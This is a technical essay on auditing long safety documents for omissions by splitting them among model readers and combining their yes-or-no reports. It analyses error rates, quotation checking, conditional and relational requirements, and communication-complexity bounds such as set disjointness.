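When one passage can meet a requirement, the report format loses nothing and OR combines the bits perfectly. Of the three kinds of loss that Xu and colleagues measure, only the readers' own mistakes remain.

Suppose the file really does lack advice on pregnancy. All 40 correct answers are no, and a single wrong yes hides the omission. If each reader wrongly answers yes with probability p, independently of the others, all k of them answer correctly with probability (1 − p)^k. The omission therefore stays hidden with probability

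1 − (1 − p)^k.

With 40 readers and p = 1%, this comes to 33%, so a team whose readers are each right 99 times out of 100 would still miss a third of the true omissions. If p is 0.1%, the figure falls to 4%, and if p is 5%, it rises to 87%. To keep the risk below 5%, the company would need p to be at most about 0.13%.

Cutting the file into smaller chunks helps only if p falls more than proportionally. With 400 one-page chunks and p still at 1%, the readers would hide an omission 98% of the time. Readers probably make fewer mistakes on one page than on ten, but they would have to make ten times fewer per chunk to hide omissions about as rarely as they did with ten-page chunks.

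Wrong noes behave quite differently. Suppose that a reader overlooks a passage that is there with probability q, and that s chunks each contain a passage meeting the requirement. If no reader gives a false yes, the coordinator wrongly reports an omission only when all s readers overlook their passages, which happens with probability q^s. At q = 5%, this is 5% for a requirement that one chunk meets and 0.25% for a requirement that two chunks meet. (A false yes from some other chunk would make the true figure slightly lower, since it would cover up the mistake by accident.)

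Repetition protects only some of a text's contents. Fox and colleagues mapped 1,791 facts in clinical notes and found 32% of them in more than one place. Among the facts that a note-writing program could plausibly get wrong, the share was higher for critical ones, at 52%. These figures are at best a rough guide, because clinical notes are much shorter than a safety file and two mentions in the same chunk would count only once towards s. But they suggest that a company should expect many of its requirements to depend on a single reader.

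An OR can therefore make up for one reader's oversight, but it keeps anything a reader reports that is not there. Dou and colleagues observed something similar in their chunk-by-chunk method. Their model read each new chunk together with the list as filled in so far, and it could keep earlier values or add to them. Wrong values persisted from chunk to chunk and filled items that should have been empty. Recall was very high, but the method scored only 38.8 out of 100 overall, compared with 43.5 when the same model searched the documents for each item instead of reading every chunk. Their answer key came from human summaries, so some of the values they counted as wrong may have been in the documents.

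### When readers make the same mistakes

The formulas assume that the readers' errors are independent, but in practice they often won't be. Suppose several chunks mention that the trials excluded pregnant women. A reader might accept this as advice on use in pregnancy, although it doesn't help a doctor decide what to do. If one reader makes that mistake, others with similar chunks probably will too, especially if they are copies of the same model.

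For a given p, this kind of correlation lowers the risk from wrong yeses. If all 40 readers always erred together, an omission would stay hidden 1% of the time instead of 33%, because a second wrong yes does no further damage. (If no two readers ever erred together, the figure would be 40%.) But the errors would cluster on particular requirements, so an average p of 1% could hide one loosely worded requirement that readers nearly always misjudge.

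Correlation between readers' errors only does harm when those errors are wrong noes. When three chunks meet a requirement and q = 5%, the chance of a false report of omission is about one in 8,000 if the readers err independently. If they always overlook the same kind of passage, the chance is one in 20, the same as if only one chunk met the requirement.

Correlated errors also make it less effective to have two readers check every chunk and accept a yes only if both give it. If their errors were independent, p, the chance of a false yes on a chunk, would fall from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of hiding an omission would fall from 33% to 0.4%. If the second reader repeats half of the first reader's false yeses, p falls only to 0.5% and the chance of hiding an omission only to 18%. Requiring two yeses also nearly doubles q, the chance of missing the relevant passage, because either reader can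 overlook it.

Using different models as the two readers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models on two large sets of benchmark results. When two models were both wrong on a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set and 60% in the other, at least about twice the baseline rate. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

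These figures don't transfer directly to coverage bits. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so two readers who are both wrong about a chunk always agree, and what matters is how often that happens. Another result in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* comes closer to measuring this. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. Evidently, most of the models often got the same question wrong.

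### Checking the quotations

A reader who wrongly marks a requirement as satisfied has to support the answer with a quotation that someone else can check. Azeem and Abualhaija treat this as the less serious error because the report attaches a sentence to the provision, which an analyst can read and reject.

Checking also takes little reading. Suppose two chunks meet each of the 49 requirements the file satisfies. The 40 readers return 2,000 yes-or-no answers, of which 98 should be yes and 1,902 should be no. At p = 1%, about 19 of the noes come back as false yeses, so there are about 117 quotations to check. At 30 words each, that is about 3,500 words, compared with 200,000 in the file. If the check catches nine in ten of the false yeses, p falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance that a false yes hides an omission falls from 33% to 4%.

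The check has two parts. First, a program can test whether the quotation occurs in the chunk. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, runs this test. If a model judges that an earlier paper refutes a novelty claim but the program cannot find the supporting quotation, the program downgrades the judgement. It accepts near matches, which is sensible because an exact test can reject genuine quotations over formatting. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports an exact test on 5.4 million quotations in a database of plants and animals. About 90% passed, and some of the failures came only from the way the database stores quotation marks.

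A genuine quotation can still fail to meet the requirement, as the sentence about excluding pregnant women does, so someone has to read the two side by side. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether quotations were genuine and whether they supported the claims in answers to 222 medical questions. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but a judge who saw only the question, the claim and its quotations found full support for just 37.1%. Nearly all the others had partial support. Searching the same source material for better quotations raised the share with full support to 85.1%, so most of the shortfall came from poorly chosen quotations rather than baseless claims. A coordinator who finds a weak quotation should therefore ask the reader for a better one before changing the yes to a no.

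The judge can also be wrong. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could tell which claims in papers by AI research agents trace back to their stated sources. The model accepted 19 of the 53 claims that do not, or 36%. A judge that let through the same share of false yeses would reduce p from 1% to 0.36%, and the chance of hiding an omission from 33% to 13%. A better judge would reduce that chance to 4%.

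None of this works for a no, because a reader who finds nothing has nothing to quote. To check a no, somebody has to reread the chunk. The coordinator can ignore most of the noes, since a no matters only when every other reader gave the same answer. If three requirements get only noes, the coordinator can send the readers a second list with just those three items. Fox and colleagues built a similar step into their system, which rechecks every fact it has marked absent and accepts a reversal only with a quotation it can verify. The quotation matters because a second round gives 40 readers another chance to produce a false yes.

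If the second round finds the advice on pregnancy, the coordinator can settle the matter by reading it. Otherwise, the coordinator has more reason to believe that the advice is missing, but still has no passage that shows this. A program described in *AI-enabled Automation for Completeness Checking of Privacy Policies* (2021) prints "NOT FOUND" beside any item that it cannot match to a sentence, whether the policy lacks the sentence or the program failed to recognise it.

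## Requirements that one yes or no per chunk cannot settle

A yes or no from each reader is enough to check for advice on use in pregnancy, because a single passage can supply that advice. Other requirements apply only in some circumstances, draw on several chunks or concern the file as a whole. The coordinator can usually still find omissions by asking a better question, but the readers' reports get longer and some checks need a second round.

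### Requirements that apply only sometimes

One item on the company's list is "if the trial stopped early, say why". Suppose the file describes only one trial. Most readers have pages that don't discuss whether it stopped early, so neither yes nor no is a good answer when the coordinator asks if their chunk meets this requirement. If "not applicable" counts as a yes, the reader of the pages on storage will answer yes, and the OR will be yes even if the file never explains an early stop. If it counts as a no, a file about a trial that ran to its planned end will get 40 noes, and the coordinator will report an omission that doesn't exist.

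No other way of using the single bit would work. A chunk can omit any mention of stopping, report a stop without explaining it, or report a stop and explain it. If the other 39 chunks don't mention stopping, the coordinator has to distinguish an unexplained stop from both no mention and an explained stop. If another chunk reports the stop without explaining it, the coordinator has to distinguish no mention from an explanation. The three kinds of chunk therefore need three different reports, but one bit allows only two.

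Two bits per chunk are enough. One records whether the chunk mentions that the trial stopped early, and the other records whether it includes a reason. The coordinator combines each bit across all chunks with OR, and reports an omission if the early stop appears in some chunk but the reason appears in none.

Conditional requirements are common in real lists. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sets out a 30-item checklist for reports of randomised trials, which includes "If relevant, why the trial ended or was stopped". A companion guide, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, lists four details to report: the reason, any outside factors that affected the decision, who made it and the funder's role. A coordinator who wanted all this would need five bits, one for whether the item applies and four for the details.

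The condition itself may be missing from the file. If the file never mentions that the trial stopped early, all 40 readers correctly report finding no mention of an early stop, and the check passes. The same problem can arise in the database of Bolzano schools. When Corman and colleagues state that it contains every pupil at a school in Merano, the ideal database determines which schools those are. If one of those schools is missing from the stored records, nobody could tell from the records that its pupils are missing too. For the trial, a coordinator can avoid the problem by checking a public trial registry, instead of the file, to find out whether it stopped early.

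Most safety files describe several trials. If a file says why trial A stopped but not why trial B did, both ORs still give 1 and don't reveal the omission. To detect it, the coordinator needs two bits for each trial, and so has to know which trials there are.

### Facts in different chunks

The file must also state the dose and how long to take it. Chunk 3 gives the dose and chunk 8 the duration. If the coordinator asks whether a chunk states both, every reader answers no, although the file contains everything it should. The solution is to split the requirement. If aᵢ records whether chunk i gives the dose and bᵢ whether it gives the duration, the file meets the requirement when

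(a₁ OR … OR a₄₀) AND (b₁ OR … OR b₄₀) = 1.

A requirement with p separate parts needs p bits from each reader, however long the chunks are.

Splitting a requirement into parts fails when the parts must refer to the same thing. If chunk 3 gives the dose for adults and chunk 8 gives the duration for children, both ORs are 1, but the file doesn't give a dose and a duration for the same group. A company that can name the patient groups in advance can ask about each part for each group, which takes six bits for two parts and three groups. Otherwise, the readers must send the names of the groups they find, so their reports grow with the number of groups.

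Arora, Sabetzadeh and Briand (2019), in *An empirical study on the potential usefulness of domain models*, give a similar example from a specification for an aerospace simulator. One requirement lets an administrator reconfigure a running simulation. If an engineer deleted it, other requirements would still mention administrators and simulations, so a check for the two words would pass. A reviewer would have to look for a requirement that connects them.

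Overlapping chunks doesn't bring together two facts that are 50 pages apart. Xu and colleagues tried an overlap of 1,000 tokens with one model and found mixed and mostly small benefits.

### Counting without counting twice

The file must also report at least three independent trials. Chunk 5 describes trials A and B, and chunk 12 discusses both again. If each reader sends a count and the coordinator adds them up, the total is four, though there are only two trials. Taking the largest count could miss trials. If chunk 12 had described a new trial, C, instead, the largest count would still be two, though there would be three trials. The readers therefore have to send trial identifiers so that the coordinator can remove duplicates.

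These reports can still be short, because no reader needs to send more than three identifiers. A reader who finds three trials has already shown that the file meets the requirement, and a reader who finds fewer sends them all. Checking for at least t items takes at most t identifiers per reader, even if the file describes hundreds, while an exact count would need every identifier.

Registration numbers make good identifiers, and Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to give them. But if one chunk calls a study "Study 301" and another calls it "the Danish trial", the coordinator may count it twice and accept a file with only two trials. Independence is harder to check because two trials with different numbers may share patients, and neither reader could tell this from a single description.

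### When the text supplies its own list

The company also requires every hazard to have a mitigation, a measure that reduces the risk. Its list doesn't name the hazards, because the file is supposed to. Asking each reader whether its chunk contains a hazard and whether it contains a mitigation would do little to check this, since a single hazard with a mitigation would turn both ORs to 1 even if other hazards had none.

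Fixed-length reports cannot settle this requirement in one round, for the same reason as with contradictions. If the rest of the file provides mitigations for every hazard but one, the coordinator's answer depends on whether chunk 12 mentions that hazard. It could be any of the n possible hazards, so the report on chunk 12 needs n bits.

Two rounds turn most of the work into an ordinary coverage check. In the first round, each reader lists the hazards in one chunk. The coordinator merges the lists into, for example, 25 hazards and sends all 25 to every reader. In the second round, each reader returns 25 bits, one for each hazard, with a 1 if the chunk mitigates it and a 0 if not. If every reader returns 0 for a hazard, no chunk mitigates it. The first-round reports still grow with the number of hazards, so the coordinator may have to allow a longer report for a chunk with many hazards or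 split the chunk further.

Readers could instead send hazards and mitigations together and leave the coordinator to match them, but a reader might then miss a mitigation that doesn't name its hazard. If chunk 22 recommends monthly blood tests without mentioning the liver, its reader is much more likely to recognise the tests as a precaution against liver damage after seeing liver damage on a list.

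If a reader overlooks a hazard in the first round and nobody else reports it, the coordinator never asks about it, which can hide an omission. The same can happen when a reader overlooks the sentence saying that a trial stopped early. In a plain coverage check, overlooking a passage cannot hide an omission.

The coordinator also has to wait for all the first-round reports before starting the second round. Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, explain this kind of waiting with two tasks that several computers share. The first task is to find deadlocks, where database transactions are stuck waiting for each other. Once a computer has found a deadlock, no information from the others can overturn the finding. The second task is to find and delete objects in memory that nothing refers to any more. A computer that finds no references to an object can't yet conclude that none exist,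 because another computer may hold one.

Hellerstein and Alvaro call a program *monotonic* if extra input can add to its output but never remove anything. By the theorem they discuss, a program can give consistent results without coordination between machines if and only if it is monotonic. *Complete CALM* (2026) puts several later versions of this result in a common form, in which the order on the inputs can vary. The finding "this hazard has a mitigation" is monotonic. A later report could overturn "this hazard has none" or any other finding of omission, including one from a plain coverage check. But the coordinator has the chunk count, so it can detect when the last report has arrived.

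European regulators make relational requirements easier to check by having companies list a medicine's hazards in the document. The European Medicines Agency's *Guidance on the format of the risk management plan (RMP)* (2018) covers the plan in which a company describes a medicine's important risks and how it will manage them. One module summarises all the safety concerns, and a later part must set out the measures for each of them in a table, so a reviewer can get the list of hazards from a single page. The template also allows the entry "None" beside a concern, which shows that the company considered it, whereas a missing row could be an oversight. But the summary may omit a hazard discussed in an earlier module, so a careful coordinator would still ask every reader to report hazards.

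### Promises made in one chunk and kept in another

Many internal gaps also depend on how chunks relate to each other. If chunk 2 says that instructions for treating an overdose will follow, those instructions become a requirement, even though the company never listed it. Chunk 31 clearly describes the symptoms of an overdose over two pages but doesn't cover treatment. The reader of chunk 31 has no reason to object because they haven't seen chunk 2.

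Two rounds work here too. The coordinator first asks readers to list promises, cross-references and unexplained abbreviations, then sends out the combined list and asks which chunks resolve them. Readers can leave out anything their own chunk resolves, which shortens the first reports considerably if most abbreviations come with an explanation.

Another option is to read the chunks in order and keep a running record, as *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does for stories. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry's boots disappears from his hotel, and much later the reader learns that the thief wanted his scent to train a hound. The paper's program keeps a pool of unresolved events like the missing boot, each stored with the development that should prompt an explanation and the explanation itself. The program removes an event once the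 story has resolved it, so any events left at the end are loose ends.

On summaries of books, GPT-4.1-mini detected 69.8% of the resolutions with this pool, compared with 58.0% when a prompt told it to watch for them. The model is well behind current ones, so its mistakes are more informative than its score. With the pool, it placed 166 resolutions too early and 11 too late. Early mistakes are more dangerous in an audit, because a promise that the model wrongly marks as kept leaves the pool and is not checked again.

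A single pass also works only if the promise comes before its fulfilment. If chunk 5 recommends blood tests and chunk 12 is the first to mention liver damage, the pool contains nothing about the liver when the reader reaches chunk 5. Unless someone reread the file, the audit would wrongly report liver damage as a hazard without a mitigation.

Recognising a promise can also take judgement. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025), which counts unresolved storylines as a common type of plot hole, argues that finding plot holes takes common sense and knowledge of the world. Promises in a safety file are usually more explicit than those in a detective story, but a heading such as "Overdose" arguably also promises advice on treatment.

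### When a mention is not enough

Some requirements are about how well the file covers a subject. If the file must explain the risk of liver damage, one sentence in chunk 13 saying that the risk exists shouldn't count. The coordinator could ask for a grade instead of a bit, with 0 for nothing, 1 for a mention and 2 for an adequate explanation, and keep the highest. A grade takes two bits, and keeping the highest is as easy as combining single bits with OR. But chunk 12 might say how common the damage is, chunk 13 which drug combinations make it more likely, and chunk 22 which tests detect it. Each would get a 1, so the highest grade would be 1 even if the three chunks together explain the risk well.

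Listing what an adequate explanation contains and checking each part separately is usually better. Hopewell and colleagues ask authors to address every item somewhere in the article "with sufficient detail and clarity", and provide an expanded checklist with bullet points for the critical elements of each item. Someone still has to decide whether a sentence is clear enough, but that question is narrower than whether the file explains the risk.

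Experiments by Arora and colleagues show how easily a list of subjects can fail to reveal missing details. Experts in three industries drew diagrams of the main concepts in their field and the relations between them. The researchers then deleted parts of real specifications at random and counted the elements of each diagram that no longer appeared anywhere in the text. The diagrams were more than four times as sensitive to the loss of whole requirements as to the loss of details such as conditions. Repetition made them less sensitive, because a concept that still appeared elsewhere looked covered. This was a simulation, and the researchers didn't test whether human analysts would notice the gaps.

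A later chunk can also withdraw what an earlier one said. If chunk 12 recommends monthly liver tests and an update in chunk 38 cancels the recommendation, the OR still gives 1. *Guidance on the Early Access to Medicines Scheme (EAMS)*, a British template for risk management plans, allows this kind of change. It lets a company remove a risk from its list of safety concerns if the company gives reasons.

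The coordinator can handle withdrawals by asking for one of three answers about each requirement: the chunk has nothing relevant, its last relevant passage meets the requirement, or its last relevant passage withdraws earlier advice. It then uses the answer from the last chunk with anything relevant. Each answer takes two bits, and the reports can arrive in any order because the chunks are numbered. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe a related technique for online shopping carts that keeps added and deleted items in separate sets, which only grow.

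The three answers work only if a withdrawal makes its subject clear and covers everything earlier in the file on that subject. If the withdrawal in chunk 38 is only "disregard section 5.2", its reader can't tell which requirements are affected, and the coordinator has to ask whoever has section 5.2.

Fuller reports from each chunk reader help with several of these problems. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) had each reader send the relevant facts, its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score, with examples to keep scores consistent between readers. Removing both this structure and the scoring guidance lowered accuracy on simple retrieval only from 99.6% to 97.1%, but it lowered the average score on English comprehension tasks from 41.2 to 25.9. A bare answer was nearly enough for looking up a single fact, as it is for plain coverage, but not for tasks that combine evidence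 from several places.

### Whether the argument works

Finally, the company requires the file's argument to establish that the drug is safe for adults. Chunk 9 explains that the kidneys clear the drug from the body. Chunk 24 says the trials enrolled only people with healthy kidneys, and chunk 33 concludes from the trials that the drug is safe for all adults. Each chunk may look reasonable on its own, but together they show that the conclusion goes beyond the evidence.

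A coordinator who foresaw the problem could add "evidence on patients with kidney disease" to the list, and a plain coverage check would find it missing. But foreseeing every such weakness is most of the work of judging the argument. The coordinator could also treat the requirement as relational, collecting the file's claims and asking which chunks support each one. That would expose a claim with no support, but somebody would still have to decide whether the combined support for each claim is strong enough.

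In its checklist, the European Medicines Agency asks reviewers about coverage, but also whether the safety specification gives "a true reflection of the safety concerns", which they can't answer by ticking off items. Hopewell and colleagues warn against using their checklist to assess the quality of a trial. A report could include all 30 items and still describe a badly designed study.

It may still be possible to divide such a requirement. If the company can state its whole argument in five pages, with a reference for every step, the coordinator can read those pages and have the chunk readers check the references. The method fails if the argument depends on something the five pages leave out.

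Experiments on question answering offer limited guidance. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested models that read documents as page images. Splitting long documents into chunks of up to 100 pages and merging the answers scored 0.193, while reading shorter documents whole scored 0.444. The researchers blame lost context between chunks and a merging step that can't recover evidence left out of the chunk answers. But the two scores come from different documents, and sending the long documents whole made little difference, so splitting may not be the main cause. For long documents, the researchers recommend selecting a few relevant pages for each question. A coordinator judging the safety argument could similarly start from the conclusion and ask for the pages it depends on, but nobody could say in advance how many rounds that would take.

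The report sizes, numbers of rounds and answers on composing in the table below follow from the definition of composing and the arguments above, and are not published results. The real examples, the theorem about waiting and the experimental findings come from the sources.

| Form | Example | One reader's report | Rounds | Does the check compose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | If the trial stopped early, say why | 2 bits | 1 | Yes |
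| Joint, with p separate parts | State the dose and the duration | p bits | 1 | Yes |
| Joint, with p parts for each of g known groups | State both for adults and for children | p × g bits | 1 | Yes |
| Counted, at least t | Report three independent trials | Up to t identifiers | 1 | Yes, if each trial has one identifier |
| Relational | Give every hazard a mitigation; keep every promise | All hazards in the chunk, then 1 bit for each hazard collected | 2 | Only the second round, once the list is fixed |
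| Adequacy, with p listed parts | Explain the risk of liver damage | p bits, or 2p if later chunks may withdraw advice | 1, or 2 if a withdrawal is unclear | Yes, if the parts capture what adequacy means |
| Holistic | Establish that the drug is safe | No known limit | Not known in advance | Possibly not |

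## How the length of the list sets the cost

The coordinator has to send the requirement list to every reader, and the readers have to send their coverage bits back. The amount of communication in each direction grows with the number of requirements and the number of readers. When a single passage can meet each requirement, computer scientists already know a good deal about how much communication the answers require, because the coverage check is a well-known problem in another form.

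### Coverage as set disjointness

Let X(i) be the set of requirements that chunk i does *not* meet. An omission is a requirement that belongs to every one of these sets. With k chunks, the file is therefore complete exactly when no requirement is common to all of them:

X(1) ∩ X(2) ∩ … ∩ X(k) = ∅.

In the earlier example with four chunks and five requirements, the dosing chunk's set of omissions contains every requirement except the maximum daily dose, and the storage chunk's set contains every requirement except storage conditions. Pregnancy advice is the only requirement in all four sets. If the storage chunk also gave the pregnancy advice, the four sets would have nothing in common.

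Deciding whether several people's private sets share an element is the *set disjointness* problem. With more than two sets, "disjoint" means that no element belongs to all of them, though any two may overlap. Braverman, Ellen and colleagues (2013) use the same link between disjointness and coverage in *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model*. In their example, each worker can do some of the tasks on a list, and the workers can cover the whole list exactly when no task is in every worker's set of tasks they cannot do.

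### How to count the bits

Communication complexity, which Andrew Yao introduced in 1979, is the study of how much people must tell each other to answer a question when each of them holds part of the data. They agree in advance on a *protocol*, a rule for who speaks next and what they send. In *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, Roughgarden (2015) explains that what people send can depend only on their own data and the messages so far. The cost of a protocol is the number of bits it uses in the worst case. The communication complexity of a question is the lowest cost of any protocol that answers it.

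Any working protocol puts an upper limit on this number. A lower limit is harder to prove because it has to hold for every possible protocol. Roughgarden gives a short proof for two readers. Suppose each reader has half of the safety file and each of the 50 requirements appears in exactly one half. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to divide the requirements between the halves, and the file is complete in all of them.

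If two different divisions led to the same messages, the first half of one file could be joined to the second half of the other without either reader noticing. Both readers would send the same messages as before, and the coordinator would again conclude that nothing is missing. The same would happen if the two remaining halves were joined, yet at least one of these mixed files lacks a requirement. A protocol that never makes this mistake therefore needs a different sequence of messages for each of the 2⁵⁰ divisions, which takes at least 50 bits. The earlier proof about contradictions counted possible reports in a similar way, but this one also covers readers who send many messages back and forth.

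Random choices can sometimes greatly reduce the number of bits a protocol needs. If two people share random numbers and accept a small chance of error, they can check whether their long strings of bits are identical by exchanging only a handful of bits. Randomness does not give a similar reduction for set disjointness. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that two people with sets drawn from m items still need to exchange on the order of m bits, even if the protocol may be wrong a third of the time. "On the order of" means up to a constant factor that does not depend on m.

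### When readers talk only to the coordinator

In the coverage check, each reader has a private channel to the coordinator. If each of k readers sends one bit for each of m requirements, the total is mk bits, or 2,000 bits for 50 requirements and 40 readers. Braverman and colleagues proved that any protocol needs on the order of mk bits, counting messages in both directions, even if it can make random choices and is allowed a small chance of error.

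Their proof requires at least on the order of log m readers. *Tribes Is Hard in the Message Passing Model* (Chattopadhyay and Mukhopadhyay, 2018) removed this condition, so the bound holds for any team of two or more. Phillips and colleagues had already proved a similar bound for producing the full list of missing items. The later results are stronger in one respect, because they show that even answering yes or no to "is anything missing?" can require about as much communication as producing the full list.

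The hard case is a requirement that exactly one chunk meets. Suppose the coordinator asks the readers one at a time about a requirement and stops at the first yes. If half of the 40 chunks meet it, the coordinator needs about two questions on average. If only one does, and it could be any of them, the coordinator needs about 20.

Treating common and rare requirements differently would save the coordinator little or nothing if about half of them are rare. The coordinator could find the rare ones fairly reliably by asking a few readers about each requirement, then tell everyone which they are so that the few readers who meet one could reply. The replies would be short, but it takes around 50 bits to describe which requirements are rare, and all 40 readers need the description. The coordinator would then send about 2,000 bits instead of receiving 2,000.

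Braverman and colleagues show that every protocol faces some version of this trade-off. They analyse random files in which each requirement is either common, so that each chunk meets it with probability one half, or rare, so that one randomly chosen chunk meets it. Nearly all of these files are complete, so a protocol that always answered "complete" would almost always be right. But the definition requires a protocol to be reliable on every file, including those with omissions. For a rare requirement, it therefore has to find evidence that some reader meets it.

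### When readers share a board

The readers need fewer bits if they can write their messages on a board that everyone sees. Braverman and Oshman, in *On Information Complexity in the Broadcast Model* (2015), proved that set disjointness then requires on the order of m log k + k bits. The logarithm is base 2, so log k is roughly the number of bits needed to name one of k readers.

To save bits, the readers take turns, and each writes down the numbers of the requirements that their chunk meets, except those already on the board. A number from 1 to 50 fits into 6 bits. If readers write one bit before each number to show that it is coming, and one bit to end their turn, the total is at most 50 × 7 + 40 = 390 bits. Any requirement whose number is not on the board at the end is an omission.

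The formula includes "+ k" because nearly every reader may have to answer. Even after 39 readers have said that their chunks contain no advice on pregnancy, the coordinator can't tell whether the file has any until the last reader answers.

The log k for each requirement is harder to prove. Before anyone writes, any of the 40 chunks could be the one that meets a rare requirement. Braverman and Oshman show that the messages in a reliable protocol must usually identify a particular reader whose chunk probably meets it. An observer's estimate of the probability that this reader's chunk meets the requirement rises from about 1/k to some fixed value, which takes on the order of log k bits of information.

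Kazemi and Jog (2026), in *Tight Information Complexity of the Coin Problem in the Broadcast Model*, proved the m log k bound more simply. In the files that Braverman and Oshman analyse, one chosen reader always meets a requirement and each of the others meets it with probability 1/k. Kazemi and Jog raise that probability to 1/√k, so that several others usually meet it too. This lets them use their result on the simpler problem of distinguishing a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads with probability 1/√k. One of OpenAI's models proved the lemma that connects the two problems after the researchers gave it the correct statement.

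For very long lists, Braverman and Oshman improve on the simple turn-taking protocol by having readers write requirements in batches. If the file is complete and z requirements are not yet on the board, at least one reader must meet z/k or more of them. Describing that many as a set takes about log k bits per requirement, instead of the log m bits it takes to write each number separately. But their protocol uses batches only while at least k² requirements remain. With 40 readers, that is 1,600 requirements, so a list of 50 is too short to benefit.

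Taking turns also takes time. Braverman and Oshman's *A Rounds vs. Communication Tradeoff for Multi-Party Set Disjointness* (2017) studies what happens when all the readers write at once in each of R rounds. Ignoring some smaller factors, the total communication is m × k^(1/R). With one round this is mk, so the board saves nothing. With two rounds and 40 readers, the multiplier falls from 40 to about 6.

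Their protocol handles the most common requirements first. In the first round, readers announce each requirement they find with only a small probability, so a requirement that 30 chunks cover appears on the board a few times instead of 30. In later rounds the probability rises, and readers skip anything already on the board. By the last round, most of the remaining requirements are either rare or missing.

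### The cost of reading the list

The bounds describe how the number of bits needed grows but leave out constant factors, so they do not prove that the company's check needs 2,000 bits. The proof by Phillips and colleagues for private channels assumes at least 3,200 requirements for each reader, or 128,000 for a team of 40.

They are also worst cases. If the two halves of a file met requirements independently of each other, two readers could settle the question with only about √m × log m bits, according to a 1986 result that Roughgarden describes. *Multi-Party Set Disjointness and Intersection with Bounded Dependence* (Braverman, Oshman and Roth, 2024) studies larger groups whose sets depend on each other only to a limited extent.

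A well-edited safety file may be closer to the hard case, because its writers try to cover each subject only once. If chunk 12 explains the risk of liver damage, chunk 27 is less likely to explain it again. But unlike the random files in the proofs, such a file probably has a table of contents, which would help the coordinator decide whom to ask first.

The theory also assumes that readers never misread their own chunks, and it does not count the work of reading. Readers in these models have unlimited computing power, so one who studies ten pages before answering yes or no adds only one bit to the total communication. Misreading matters a great deal in practice, as the earlier figures for false yeses show.

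Most importantly for the coordinator, everyone in these models knows the list from the start, so nobody has to send it. In the company's audit, sending the list takes far more words than returning the answers. If each requirement takes 20 words to state, the list has 1,000 words, and 40 readers together read 40,000 words of instructions. Their 2,000 bits of answers would fit into 250 characters, or about 40 words of English. Even with the supporting quotations, the readers would send back only about 3,500 words.

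The readers also have to read the 200,000-word file itself, so the list adds a fifth to their reading. Smaller chunks increase this share. With 400 one-page chunks, the readers would read 400,000 words of instructions, twice the length of the file.

The list also competes with the text for each reader's attention. Suppose that a reader can handle 6,000 words reliably, just enough for ten pages and the company's present list. A longer list leaves room for less text, so the coordinator needs more readers, and each of them has to read the longer list:

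| Requirements | Words in the list | Words of text per reader | Readers | Words of instructions read in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 40 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 100,000 |
| 150 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 67 | 201,000 |
| 250 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000,000 |

Five times as many requirements can lead to 25 times as much reading of instructions. If a text of N words is split among readers who can each take in L words, including a list of ℓ words, they read about N × ℓ / (L − ℓ) words of instructions in total. This total grows without limit as the length of the list approaches L. A model with a very large context window is less likely to run out of room, but it still has to process the list alongside every chunk.

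With 250 requirements, the coordinator would do better to divide the list as well as the text. Two readers could take each chunk, each checking it against 125 requirements. Each reader would have 2,500 words of instructions and room for 3,500 words of text, so the file would need 58 chunks and 116 readers. Together they would read the file twice, but their total reading, including the instructions, would fall from 1.2 million words to about 690,000.

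Sending each requirement only to the chunks where it seems to belong would reduce the number of words sent even further, but it could produce false reports of omission when the relevant sentence is in an unexpected chunk. The coordinator can safely stop asking about a requirement once someone has found a passage that meets it and someone else has checked the passage. If the readers work one after another and each receives only the outstanding requirements, a requirement met by a single, randomly placed chunk goes to about 20 readers on average instead of 40. This would roughly halve the 40,000 words, although the audit would take much longer. The coordinator could also leave out requirements that readers already know to look for, provided they all know the same ones.

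### Claims of omission and claims of completeness

Suppose somebody has read the whole file and tells the coordinator what they found. Roughgarden describes a version of communication complexity that fits this situation. A *prover*, who can see everyone's data, writes a proof on the board. The others do not exchange messages. Each checks the proof against their own data, and the proof succeeds only if they all accept it. The cost is the length of the proof.

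The number of bits a proof needs can depend heavily on which answer is being proved. A prover can show that two strings of a million bits each differ by naming a position where they differ and giving the two values there, which takes about 21 bits. Proving that the strings are identical takes about a million bits.

Claims about the safety file differ in a similar way. "Pregnancy is missing" picks out one of 50 requirements, so it takes about log m bits to state, or about 6 here. But all 40 readers have to confirm it, because the advice could be in any chunk. If the claim is false, one reader can refute it by producing the passage.

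Proving that nothing is missing takes more bits than proving that something is. The prover can point to a chunk that meets each requirement. With m requirements and k chunks, this takes about m log k bits, or 300 bits for 50 requirements and 6-bit pointers. When the file is split between two readers, the earlier argument about mixing halves shows that any method of proof needs at least 50 bits. If the same proof worked for two different ways of dividing the requirements between the readers, both readers would also accept it for a mixed file with something missing.

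Each pointer is easy to check, however, because only one reader has to look at it. Braverman and colleagues use this kind of check in their work on dividing tasks. The coordinator makes sure that every task is assigned, then sends the workers their assignments, and each worker replies whether they can do all of theirs. In the audit, each requirement would go to a single reader, so the readers would receive about 1,000 words of requirements in total instead of 40,000.

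The quotations that readers return with each yes can serve as these pointers if they include page numbers. When the file is complete, a second auditor can then check the audit without reading all 400 pages. If a quotation is irrelevant, the auditor has to ask all 40 readers about that requirement, because another chunk may still meet it.

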